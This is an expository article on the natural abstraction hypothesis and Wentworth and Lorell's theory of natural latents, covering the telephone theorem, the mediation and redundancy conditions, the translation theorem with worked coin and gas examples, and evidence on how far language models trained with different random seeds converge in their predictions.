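# Natural latents and the natural abstraction hypothesis: the mathematics, the evidence and the scope

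## The hypothesis and the two standards for judging it

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that many different minds, human and artificial, end up with roughly the same high-level concepts ("tree", "gear", "temperature") because the physical world favours those concepts over the countless others a mind might have used. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want), gave the hypothesis its usual form in 2021. He and David Lorell have since built a mathematical theory around it, the theory of natural latents, which concerns when one agent can translate its concepts into another's. The idea that some categories follow the structure of nature is much older. Philosophers call such categories natural kinds, as Chan, Lang and Jenner note in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a long review of Wentworth's work. Philosophers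 dispute whether artefacts can be natural kinds, but under Wentworth's hypothesis "car" is probably as natural a concept as "tree".

### Three claims in one

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, split the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself can carry all the information that matters far away from it.
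- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox you need only one number from it, the angle through which it has turned. An engineer can model a resistor with the rule V = IR instead of tracking its molecules. A physicist can describe a box of gas by its energy, volume and number of molecules, because collisions amplify any small uncertainty about individual molecules until nothing else about the starting state helps with prediction. The loose claim that many systems can be summarized by a few variables is hardly controversial. Billions of things could conceivably affect the speed of a sled, but experimenters get consistent speeds by controlling perhaps a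 dozen. In his lecture slides *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth argues that something like this has to be true fairly often for science to work as it does.

Wentworth classed abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. He called convergence more mathematical, since ideally someone would prove theorems about which learners arrive at which summaries, though he expected to need experiments even to find out what the theorems should be. But convergence would remain partly empirical even with a theorem. The theorem would presumably have the form "any learner with property P, in an environment with property Q, comes to use summary S", and someone would still have to measure whether a particular brain or trained network has property P.

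Convergence also combines several claims, which Chan and colleagues separated. Two minds might draw on the same small pool of information and still form different concepts from it. For example, one might track a gear's rotation speed $\omega$ and its temperature $T$, while another tracks only the combination $a\omega + bT$. Varying $a$ and $b$ smoothly gives a continuous family of slightly different concepts, and if minds could settle anywhere in that family, "the same concept" would mean very little. The hypothesis therefore needs the concepts in actual use to be roughly discrete, with gaps between them. It also needs different minds to learn some of the same concepts. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but learns one from a few examples on arriving somewhere snowy. The corresponding claim is that any general-purpose mind could do the same with any natural concept, unless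 the concept is too complex for it to hold.

Word learning suggests that something like this is true of people. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth considered how a baby learns the word "apple". A million-bit image can take $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ forms, and a rule for picking out apples could in principle divide those forms in any way, so a learner with no prior leaning would need roughly $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ labelled examples. Babies need only one or two, so they must start with strong expectations about what sort of thing gets a word. This seems right, but human babies all have similar brains, so the argument is only weak evidence about other kinds of minds.

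### Why alignment researchers care

People care about trees, music and their friends, but not about the exact state of the quantum fields that make up trees and friends. They cared about these things long before anyone knew that quantum fields existed. A person's wants are therefore a function of things in that person's own model of the world. Such things are called latents, which are variables in an agent's model that the agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain or summarise what it does observe.

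To pursue a human goal, an AI system needs some internal counterpart of the human latent, and its designers need to know where that counterpart is. Asking people to judge outcomes directly doesn't remove either need. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is quietly under way in an obscure country. The person strongly prefers the world without the genocide, but will probably miss the difference and rank the worlds alike unless the system already treats it as important enough to show them.

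Checking a system for its goals creates the same need. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, can sometimes reduce part of a network to a simpler equivalent circuit. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* says most of the value for alignment lies in the harder task of matching structures inside the network to things outside it that people have concepts for. Even if a network and a person make the same predictions, their internal concepts could in principle be so different that no faithful matching exists. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, a faithful matching should usually exist. If it's false, researchers may have to put much more work into making AI systems use human concepts in the first place.

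How much easier alignment would become is a separate question. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Implications and Evidence* (2021) describes the most hopeful scenario, "alignment by default", in which a network trained only to predict the world forms a simple representation of human values, and further training attaches the system's goals to that representation. Wentworth gave this a 10–20% chance of working, even if the network did form the representation. One problem is that a network that can form a concept of human values can also form a concept of what people say about their values, which fits human feedback better. Shared concepts would therefore make it possible to specify the right goal, but no easier than specifying the wrong one.

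### One coin, four quantities

To prove anything about matching concepts, we need a way to measure how much we can learn about one thing from another. Suppose a referee flips a fair coin out of sight and phones the result to Alice and to Bob. Each phone line garbles the result 10% of the time, independently of the other. Call the flip $\Lambda$, what Alice hears $X_1$ and what Bob hears $X_2$. The two reports are observables, the parts of the world that the agents make predictions about, and the flip is a latent.

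Entropy is the amount of uncertainty in a variable, in bits:

$$H(\Lambda) = -\sum_{\lambda} P(\lambda)\log_2 P(\lambda)$$

For a fair coin this comes to 1 bit, and for a two-headed coin it would be 0.

Mutual information is the amount by which uncertainty about one variable falls, on average, when one learns another: $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$. Alice would get the whole bit over a perfect line, but over the bad line she gets 0.53 bits about the flip. She gets only 0.32 bits about Bob's report because noise enters twice between the two reports, which agree 82% of the time.

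Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, knowing one of them doesn't help predict the other. If the coin landed heads, Bob hears "heads" with probability 0.9, whatever Alice heard. In symbols, $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) = 0$. The flip accounts for all of the dependence between the two reports, and a latent that does this is called a mediator.

KL divergence is the average extra cost, in bits, of predicting with a distribution $Q$ when $P$ is true:

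$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

A bookmaker who doesn't know about the referee and treats the two reports as independent fair coins would set the correct odds on each report, but the odds on the pair would be worse than the true odds by an average of 0.32 bits per round. This equals the mutual information between the reports, because mutual information is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution and the one that treats the variables as independent. If a proposed mediator leaves the two reports slightly dependent, KL divergence measures how far the mediator falls short in bits.

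### Information at a distance

Wentworth's starting idea was that an abstraction of a thing is the information about it that remains relevant far away, where "far away" can mean across the gearbox or later in time. There should usually be little such information, because physical influence is local. Whatever reaches a distant place has passed through many layers, and nearly every layer adds noise.

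*The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) made this more precise. It is named after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let $M_0 \to M_1 \to M_2 \to \dots$ be a Markov chain, in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. For example, $M_0$ might be the temperature of a toaster and the later variables successive layers of the surrounding air. The mutual information $I(M_0; M_n)$ can't rise as $n$ increases and can't fall below zero, so it approaches a limit. Near the limit, each further step loses almost no information, so in the long run information about $M_0$ either passes down the chain practically unchanged or disappears.

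In the coin example, if every player in the line garbles the flip 10% of the time, the first player has 0.53 bits of information about it and the tenth has less than 0.01. If only the first player garbles it and the rest repeat what they hear faithfully, the last player still has 0.53 bits, however long the line is.

Perfect transmission requires that some quantity computed from one layer equal, with certainty, a quantity computed from the next. Wentworth called this a deterministic constraint. The total energy of an isolated box of gas satisfies such a constraint. For variables with finitely many values, Lang shows in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* that $M_1$ and $M_2$ carry equal information about $M_0$ exactly when $P(M_0 \mid m_1) = P(M_0 \mid m_2)$ for every pair of values $m_1$ and $m_2$ that can occur together.

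Wentworth himself pointed out a loophole. Suppose we cut two pieces of string to match an original, each with an independent error of standard deviation $\sigma$, and throw the original away. We then cut two pieces to match each of those, and so on. No string exactly matches the one before it, so an exact constraint between layers holds only in the limit. But the average length drifts less with each layer, because the errors increasingly cancel, and the variance it accumulates is $\sigma^2\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots\right) = \sigma^2$. Partial information about the original length therefore survives, and the average at the far end estimates that length as well as a single direct measurement would.

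### Empirical contact and scope

The Telephone theorem leaves open whether the summary is low-dimensional, so it doesn't prove abstractability. Wentworth once described the claim about low-dimensional summaries as "now basically proven", while conceding that he hadn't yet dealt with the dimension of the summary. Chan and colleagues replied that the dimension was the whole claim. They point out in their appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, that the theorem also applies to a chain in which every layer passes on everything, where the summary is as big as the original system.

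Empirical contact and scope are two useful standards for judging the hypothesis. Empirical contact is how much people have measured a theory's quantities and tested its predictions on real minds or trained networks. Scope is the range of minds, concepts and parts of the world that a claim is supposed to cover.

A theorem can be proven and still be untested empirically, because its conclusion is certain only given its premises, and perhaps nobody has checked whether anything real satisfies them. Sometimes it isn't clear how to check. The definitions in this area all start by dividing a system into variables, and the results can depend heavily on how it is divided. Chan and colleagues give the example of two particles whose positions are always either both positive or both negative. The two positions share information, but they argue that this shared information disappears if the variables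 are instead the centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Physicists use both descriptions, and no theorem establishes which one is right.

Counting bits also doesn't measure how much computation it takes to extract the information. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and if such a function is mathematically invertible, the mutual information between its input and output is still maximal. Two minds could therefore hold exactly the same information about the world, in the sense of the theorems, while neither could make practical use of the other's version. The alignment motivation for the hypothesis has the stronger requirement that people can recognise the concepts.

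The Telephone theorem falls short on scope because it concerns infinitely long chains. A gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but in another galaxy it is lost in the noise. Most of the concepts people care about apply at intermediate distances, such as those few feet, so the theorem can be correct and still fail to cover them.

The hypothesis has a different problem with scope, since "a wide variety of cognitive architectures" has no stated boundary. When the AXRP interviewer asked which agents it covered, Wentworth answered that the mathematics didn't address this yet. By 2023 his working answer was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". That plausibly includes both brains and neural networks, but it is still far from a checkable list of systems.

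The theorems, the hypothesis and the research programme can also succeed or fail separately. Wentworth had hoped to prove that abstractions lead to a mathematically convenient class of probability distributions, the exponential family. By 2023 he had concluded that the proof was wrong and that there was an 80% chance the statement was false too. This is hardly evidence about whether an AI system will have a concept of trees. Conversely, every theorem could be correct and the hypothesis still false, if real networks don't meet the theorems' conditions.

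The programme could stall while other researchers settle the question. Chan and colleagues noted that it had produced no major experiment almost two years after Wentworth announced a plan for testing the hypothesis, and they thought interpretability researchers were already making progress on whether different networks learn the same things. The programme is small, with an estimated one to ten full-time workers according to *Natural abstractions*, an entry in the Shallow Review survey of AI safety research. Much of the programme's published work is mathematics, including the result in Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) that certain conditions on a latent are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that it can be translated between agents.

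## When one agent's concept can be translated into another's

Two people can agree on every prediction and still have models of the world with radically different internal structures. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous, and Wentworth and Lorell start from it in *Natural Latents*. In their setup, Alice knows that Bob's predictions match hers but knows almost nothing about the concepts behind his. They ask when she can be sure that her concept is a function of his, so that anyone who knew the state of Bob's concepts could work out the state of hers.

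Their answer is a pair of conditions on Alice's latent, mediation and redundancy. They call a latent that satisfies both a natural latent.

### Same predictions, different latents

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model, $M^A$ and $M^B$, of the same two observables. In the example of the coin and the phone lines, each of them heard only one report. Here both of them make predictions about both observables, and the predictions agree:

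$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid M^A) = P(X_1, X_2 \mid M^B)$$

Alice explains the observables with a latent $\Lambda^A$, and Bob explains them with a latent $\Lambda^B$. Each latent can consist of many variables, and the two can look nothing alike. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, for example, Alice treats a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network.

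A latent $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation if it is a mediator, as the coin flip was for the two reports:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The mediation error is the KL divergence between the agent's actual distribution and the one in which this equation holds exactly. With two observables it equals $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.

A latent satisfies redundancy if each observable alone is enough to give its value. In the exact case there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ such that

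$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

Real observables usually leave a little uncertainty about $\Lambda$, so the approximate version requires only that $H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \varepsilon$ for every $i$, where $\varepsilon$ is the redundancy error. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a photograph of a bicycle, in which almost any small patch of the frame shows the bicycle's colour.

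Suppose two strangers in the same city each send a postcard. Each card has a legible postmark with the city's name, and the cards are otherwise unrelated. The city is redundant because you can read it off either card. It also mediates, because once you know the city, reading one card doesn't help you guess what is on the other. Both conditions hold exactly, so the city is a natural latent.

Other latents over the postcards meet only one of the two conditions. The whole text of the first card is a mediator, because once you know it, the first card can't tell you anything more about the second. But it isn't redundant, because you can't reconstruct the first message from the second card. The first letter of the city's name is redundant but isn't a mediator. If all you know is "M", seeing that the first card is in Spanish should still make you expect Spanish on the second.

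### A mediator fixes every redundant latent

In the exact case, the paper's main theorem is that every redundant latent $\Lambda'$ is a function of every mediator $\Lambda$.

To prove this, fix a value of the mediator. The observables $X_1$ and $X_2$ are now independent, so anything computed from $X_1$ alone is independent of anything computed from $X_2$ alone. In particular, $f_1(X_1)$ is independent of $f_2(X_2)$. But these are the same variable, $\Lambda'$, so $\Lambda'$ is independent of itself. If $p$ is the probability that $\Lambda'$ takes some particular value, then

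$$p = P(f_1(X_1) \text{ and } f_2(X_2) \text{ both take that value}) = p \cdot p$$

The only solutions are $p = 0$ and $p = 1$. Once the mediator is known, no uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ remains.

The same idea gives a bound when the conditions hold only approximately. Our uncertainty about $\Lambda'$, once we know $\Lambda$, splits into a part that $X_1$ would remove and a part that would remain even then:

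$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1)$$

The last term is at most the redundancy error. To bound the other term, notice that $X_2$ nearly gives away $\Lambda'$. So $X_1$ can't tell us much more about $\Lambda'$ than it tells us about $X_2$:

$$I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$$

Here $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$ is the mediation error, and $H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$ is again at most the redundancy error. Adding everything up gives the bound in the paper:

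$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

Wentworth and Lorell derive it with diagrams. They draw the mediator with an arrow to each observable, then attach one copy of the redundant latent to $X_1$ and another to $X_2$. Each attachment adds at most one redundancy error, and the mediator ends up between two copies of the same variable. The proof needs two distinct observables because each copy attaches to a different one. If there are more than two, any two that satisfy the conditions are enough.

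### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent

Now suppose a latent is natural, meaning that it meets both conditions. Three corollaries follow almost immediately.

Since the natural latent is redundant, it is a function of every mediator. Every other mediator therefore contains all the information in the natural latent and possibly more, so the natural latent is the smallest mediator. In the postcard example, anyone who can fully explain the connection between the two postcards has enough information to name the city.

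Since the natural latent is also a mediator, every redundant latent is a function of it, which makes it the largest redundant latent. If you know the city, you can work out anything you could learn from each postcard separately, such as the city's first letter or its country.

If two latents are natural over the same observables, each is a function of the other. They carry the same information under different labels, as "Munich" and "München" do. In the approximate case, the entropy of latent A given latent B is at most B's mediation error plus twice A's redundancy error, and the same bound holds with A and B swapped.

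"Largest" here means that every other redundant latent is a function of this one. *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* gives a short proof that, in the exact case, this is equivalent to having the highest entropy of any redundant latent. Let $Z$ be a redundant latent with the highest entropy, and let $Y$ be another redundant latent. The pair $(Z, Y)$ is also redundant, because each observable determines both parts. So the pair can't have more entropy than $Z$, which means $Y$ must be a function of $Z$. This equivalence helps with computation, because searching for high entropy is easier than comparing a candidate with every other redundant latent.

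According to the post, when no natural latent exists, the smallest mediator has more entropy than the largest redundant latent, and any latent of intermediate size has to trade mediation error against redundancy error. This trade-off disappears as the gap between the two entropies shrinks.

### The translation theorem

Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the distribution of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each uses a latent that mediates between the two variables. By the translation theorem, Alice can be certain that her latent $\Lambda^A$ is a function of Bob's latent $\Lambda^B$, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if $\Lambda^A$ is natural.

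The "if" direction is the corollary about smallest mediators. In approximate form, once we know Bob's latent, the remaining uncertainty about Alice's is at most Bob's mediation error plus twice Alice's redundancy error.

The "only if" direction depends on two unusual latents that Bob is free to choose. The first is $\Lambda^B = X_1$, the first observable itself. This always mediates, because once $X_1$ is known, $X_2$ can add no information about it. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might use, it must therefore be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also choose $X_2$, so Alice's latent must be a function of $X_2$ as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. A version of this argument appeared about a year earlier in *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, which describes it as the main argument for singling out natural latents.

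This direction is weaker than it may sound, because few real agents would explain the world by memorising half of it. It concerns what Alice can guarantee when she knows only that Bob's latent mediates. In the example of the two bad phone lines, the coin flip mediates between the reports, but each report leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the flip. If Alice's latent is the flip and Bob's is too, hers translates perfectly even though it isn't natural. If Bob's latent is the first report, it lacks 0.47 bits of the information needed to recover hers. Two agents can therefore share a concept that fails the redundancy condition, and Alice might be able to count on this if she knew more about how Bob thinks.

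The theorem also assumes that Alice's latent mediates. Readers of *Natural Latents* pointed out in the comments that this assumption can't be dropped. A constant, such as the number 7, is a function of anything Bob could use, so it translates perfectly but carries no information. Redundancy makes a latent translatable, while mediation ensures that it leaves out nothing the observables have in common.

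This means the conditions can be divided between the agents. One commenter imagined a person whose concept is redundant and an AI system whose latents mediate, with the two agreeing in advance about some future observations. The AI system could gather the evidence, and the person could in principle read the value of the concept from the system's latents without seeing the observations. The remaining difficulty, according to the same commenter, is that people often care about things that ordinary sensor readings don't determine. Wentworth's hidden genocide is an example, since the pictures would hardly show it.

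Alice's and Bob's latents each exist only in their owner's model, so it isn't obvious what it means for Alice's to be a function of Bob's. If Alice computes her latent from the observables, Bob can add the same computation to his model, and both latents then have a joint distribution. In a March 2025 version of the paper, also called *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell allowed latents with randomness of their own. They then had to assume that the two agents' latents are related only through the observables, and the guarantee was weaker, because Bob could reproduce Alice's latent only up to independent noise.

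Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the theorem to protect their concepts against future changes of theory. General relativity replaced Newton's account of gravity, but Newtonian predictions still hold in the appropriate limit. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory introduces latents that explain all the interactions between those parts, then any natural latent in the old theory is a function of the latents in the new one. The old theorist can check the conditions without knowing the new theory. The result applies only to the parts of the world where the old predictions were right.

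### Two batches of coin flips

The paper has one numerical example. Carol has a coin with an unknown bias, and before flipping it she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which for heads and tails is the majority result. Then she flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches of flips are $X_1$ and $X_2$.

The bias is an exact mediator, because flips of a coin with a known bias are independent. The median of the first batch is approximately redundant, because Carol can calculate it exactly from the first batch and can usually guess it from the second. A coin that came up heads 700 times in one batch will almost certainly come up heads more often than tails in the other.

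Wentworth and Lorell calculated how much uncertainty is left when Carol guesses. Only the number of heads in each batch matters, so they used a short script to sum over the $1001^2$ combinations, which gave an average of 0.058 bits. They also checked the figure by hand. Carol is seriously unsure only when the coin is nearly fair. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.03$ in either direction, so she is seriously unsure over about 0.06 of the range of possible biases. Her uncertainty there is roughly one bit, which averages to about 0.06 bits over the whole range.

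The mediation error is 0 and the redundancy error is 0.058 bits, so by the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most $0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12$ bits of uncertainty about the median. This bound counts the redundancy error twice, but the first batch gives the median exactly, so using a separate error for each batch lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The true figure, calculated from the distribution of majorities at each bias, is about 0.04 bits, so even the looser bound is only about three times too high.

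But neither latent in this example is natural. The median is far from being a mediator, because the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information and about 2.9 bits remain shared once the median is known. The bias does mediate, but no batch of flips gives its exact value. The example shows that the bound is usable, but the paper has no similar calculation for a latent that satisfies both conditions.

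### Temperature in a box of gas

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas. The gas is at equilibrium in a fixed container, and the observables are the detailed states of two chunks of gas some distance apart. Each chunk is much smaller than the container but contains a huge number of molecules.

Temperature satisfies approximate redundancy because you can estimate it very precisely from either chunk, and the two estimates will almost certainly agree closely. It also satisfies approximate mediation because the molecules move chaotically, so once you know the temperature, the exact positions and velocities in one chunk give you practically no more information about those in the other. Temperature should therefore be a natural latent, or at least very close to one.

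Suppose Bob is a physicist who has never heard of temperature and explains the connection between the chunks by tracking every molecule in the gas between them. His latent is a mediator, so it must contain the temperature. *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier post by Wentworth and Lorell, uses this case. It also considers a single bit that records whether the gas is above 50°C. This bit is redundant, and anyone who knows the temperature can work it out, but it is too coarse to be a mediator.

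Which latent is natural depends on what the agents are unsure about. The 2025 paper fixes the container and leaves only the temperature uncertain. The earlier post uses pressure and temperature together as the latent, because two chunks may also share an unknown density.

It also depends on the size of the observables. The speed of one molecule is very weak evidence about the temperature, so redundancy would fail badly if the observables were single molecules. Wentworth and Lorell advise grouping many small observables into a few large ones before applying the theorems, because this usually gives much smaller errors.

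The paper supports the gas example with a physical argument but no numbers. It skips over the fact that each chunk gives the temperature to many decimal places but not exactly, as the redundancy condition formally requires. The conditions are easier to meet in the stochastic form, where each observable only has to give as much information about the latent as all the observables do together. Lorell (2026), in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, proved that if two observables with finitely many values have a good stochastic natural latent, they also have a deterministic one whose total error is at most a constant multiple as large.

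### When natural latents exist

Not every pair of observables has a natural latent. An exact natural latent exists if and only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given the value of some deterministic constraint between them. Redundancy amounts to such a constraint, like the one behind perfect transmission in the Telephone theorem, and mediation means that nothing else connects the two observables.

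We can find the constraint by drawing a graph with the possible values of $X_1$ in one column, the possible values of $X_2$ in another, and a line between any two values that can occur together. A redundant latent must have the same value at both ends of every line, and so throughout any connected piece of the graph. The largest redundant latent is therefore the label of the piece containing the observed values. *Does An (Approximately) Deterministic Maximal Redund Always Exist?* uses essentially this construction. In the postcard example, the graph has one piece per city, because a card from Munich never arrives with a card from Madrid.

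With the two phone lines, every combination of reports can occur. Each report on one line connects to both heads and tails on the other, so the whole graph is one piece and the only exactly redundant latent is a constant. The same is true whenever every combination of values has nonzero probability. An exact natural latent then exists only if the observables are independent, and it is a constant.

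This matters because almost any real measurement has some noise. Two thermometers in the same room can disagree by ten degrees, though they almost never do. The exact theorems therefore apply to almost nothing outside mathematics, and applying the theory to real systems depends on the approximate versions and the size of the errors. In the gas, the errors should be tiny, since the chance of reading 10°C from one chunk and 20°C from another is practically zero. With two single flips of a coin of unknown bias, the errors are so large that Wentworth and Lorell count it as a case with no good natural latent.

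The paper also describes a more general kind of system where natural latents should be common. Suppose that over some period, part of a system's state is almost certainly conserved while the rest gets thoroughly scrambled. The conserved part is then approximately a natural latent between the system's initial and final states. This resembles the situation in the Telephone theorem, except that the two states are a definite time apart instead of infinitely far along a chain.

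### What the theorem assumes

The translation theorem depends on three assumptions about the agents.

- Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two observables. They can disagree about everything else, but an AI system that predicts some part of the world better than people do is outside the theorem for that part. The allowance for error covers mediation and redundancy, and it doesn't always extend to small disagreements in prediction.
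- They divide the world into the same observables. The theorem starts after someone has decided what $X_1$ and $X_2$ are.
- Both of their latents mediate, at least approximately. This is a condition on each agent's model, so it's enough that Bob treats the observables as independent given his latent. But Bob's latent then has to account for everything that connects the two observables, and a single concept rarely does that. The theorem is about the whole bundle of latents that he uses to connect them.

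The agreed division may be the hardest of these to justify. In the comments on *Natural Latents: The Math*, a reader described three boxes of doughnuts. All three have the same ratio of big doughnuts to small ones, but only the first two have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate. If the observables are whole doughnuts, one from each box, the first two have a connection that the third lacks, which interferes with finding a natural latent for all three. Another reader suggested treating size and flavour as separate observables, so that size could have its own latent, but admitted that one could probably find such a division for any set of objects, even completely unrelated ones. If agents may divide the world however they like, calling a latent "natural" means much less.

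One commenter hoped that physics would lead any agent to start from small regions of space and time, because influence travels through space and time and an agent's sensors and limbs are in particular places. This is plausible for chunks of gas, but it is less clear how it would work for concepts such as "debt" or "promise", whose instances don't occupy neat regions.

### What the theorem leaves open

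The theorem does not show that natural latents exist in any particular domain. There are good physical reasons to expect one in a box of gas. To show that "tree" or "fairness" corresponds to one, someone would have to name the observables and estimate the two errors. A reviewer of *Natural Latents: The Math* said that which properties of environments and agents lead to many natural latents is an open question.

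The theorem also doesn't imply that a real agent represents a natural latent when one exists. It counts only bits, so it sets no limit on how hard it is to compute Alice's latent from Bob's. The physicist who tracks every molecule has enough information to calculate the temperature, but may never have done so. The same reviewer worried that an AI system with enough computing power might replace the concept "tree" with a complete catalogue of types of tree. The theorems would still hold, but a person might struggle to find "tree" inside the system.

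Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect agents to represent natural latents. A system that has to predict one thing from another through a narrow channel benefits from passing along as little as possible, and the natural latent is the smallest variable that suffices. A system that has to cope with unreliable inputs should rely on what it can recover from any of them, and the natural latent is the largest such variable. Both arguments seem reasonable, and they bear more directly on convergence than the rest of the theory does. But the paper presents them as intuitions, with no experiment and no theorem about which learners end up with which variables.

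The theorem also doesn't provide a method for finding natural latents in a neural network. Nobody has labeled the observables or the latents in the network's numerical activity, and knowing that a translation exists doesn't tell you where to look. The paper concedes that even two agents who want to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world. When a reader asked about applications to AI safety in the comments on *Natural Latents*, a co-author replied that anyone trying to apply the work directly to large language models was probably "very deeply confused" about natural abstractions, language and agency. Their own plan was to finish the core theory of agency first.

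## Two agents whose predictions almost agree

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the observables, but no two real agents meet this assumption.

Language models show how hard it is for two agents' predictions to almost agree. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models that were identical except for the random seed, which fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. It measured the KL divergence between their predictions for each token (a word or piece of a word), using five seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The predictions first converged, while the models were learning little more than how common each word is. They then diverged sharply as the models began to use context, even though every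 model was getting better at predicting text. After that, the larger models' predictions slowly converged again, but the smallest models finished about as far apart as they had started. Agreement was best on frequent words and function words such as "the". It was worse on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare words the models finished further apart than they began.

These models are tiny by current standards, and agreement improved with size. But most of the concepts in the natural abstraction hypothesis are named by nouns, and nouns are among the words the copies agreed on least. Training can also go wrong in only some copies. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports that two of nine retrained copies of the 410-million-parameter model ended up much further from the rest, and both had sudden spikes in error during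 training.

Two agents' distributions can be within a small KL divergence of each other even when their natural latents do not carry approximately the same information, as Wentworth showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). A theorem ruling this out would have been useful for comparing a person with an AI system, because the two differ by far more than a random seed.

### A million-bit channel

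Alice and Bob are about to use a channel that takes in a million random bits, $X_1$, and puts out a million bits, $X_2$. Either the channel copies its input, so that $X_2 = X_1$, or it is broken and $X_2$ is unrelated noise. Alice is almost sure that it copies, and Bob is almost sure that it's broken. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of $2^{-50}$, about one in a quadrillion:

$$P_{\text{Alice}} = (1-2^{-50})\,P_{\text{copy}} + 2^{-50}\,P_{\text{noise}}$$

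$$P_{\text{Bob}} = 2^{-50}\,P_{\text{copy}} + (1-2^{-50})\,P_{\text{noise}}$$

Suppose the output matches the input. Alice gives this pair of strings a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, because there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible inputs. Bob's probability is $2^{50}$ times smaller, since almost all of it comes from his small allowance for copying. If the output is noise, Alice's probability is $2^{50}$ times smaller than Bob's. The KL divergence between the two distributions is therefore about 50 bits in either direction. Without the small allowances, it would be a million bits in one direction and infinite in the other.

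Alice uses the message $X_1$ as her latent. It mediates exactly. She can read it off the input with certainty, and she can read it off the output unless the channel is broken, in which case she is missing a million bits. A million is about $2^{20}$, so her redundancy error is

$$2^{-50} \times 2^{20} = 2^{-30} \text{ bits,}$$

or about a billionth of a bit. Bob uses an empty latent, which carries no information. It is trivially redundant, and it fails to mediate only if the channel copies, so his mediation error is also about $2^{-30}$ bits.

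One latent holds a million bits and the other holds none, although both are natural to within a billionth of a bit. Longer messages widen the gap. With an $N$-bit message and an allowance of $2^{-n}$, the KL divergence is about $n$ bits and the errors are about $N \cdot 2^{-n}$. If $N = 2^{n/2}$, the errors shrink towards zero as $n$ grows, while the gap between the latents grows exponentially.

### Changing the measure of closeness

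A disagreement of fifty bits is tiny compared with the two million bits that Alice and Bob are predicting, but it is enormous for a yes-or-no question, so KL divergence may be the wrong measure.

One alternative is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Alice gives the event "output matches input" a probability of almost 1 and Bob gives it almost 0, so the distance between them is close to its maximum. A theorem about agents who are close in this sense wouldn't have to cover Alice and Bob. But total variation doesn't directly limit errors measured in bits. If one agent is certain that the channel copies its input and another is 99.9% sure, the distance is only 0.001, yet the message has a redundancy error of zero for the first agent and about 1,000 bits for the second.

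Wentworth was also reluctant to give up KL divergence, because he hoped to connect the theory to thermodynamics. According to a reply in the comments on *Natural Latents*, the existing proofs rely heavily on KL divergences of independent parts adding up, and many other measures lack this property.

Changing how closeness is measured has worked for a related problem about neural networks. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that turn each input $x$ into a vector $f(x)$ and each possible answer $y$ into a vector $g(y)$, and give that answer a probability proportional to $e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}$. Many language models produce their predictions this way. Under a mild condition, if two such networks make identical predictions, an invertible linear transformation turns one network's vectors into the other's.

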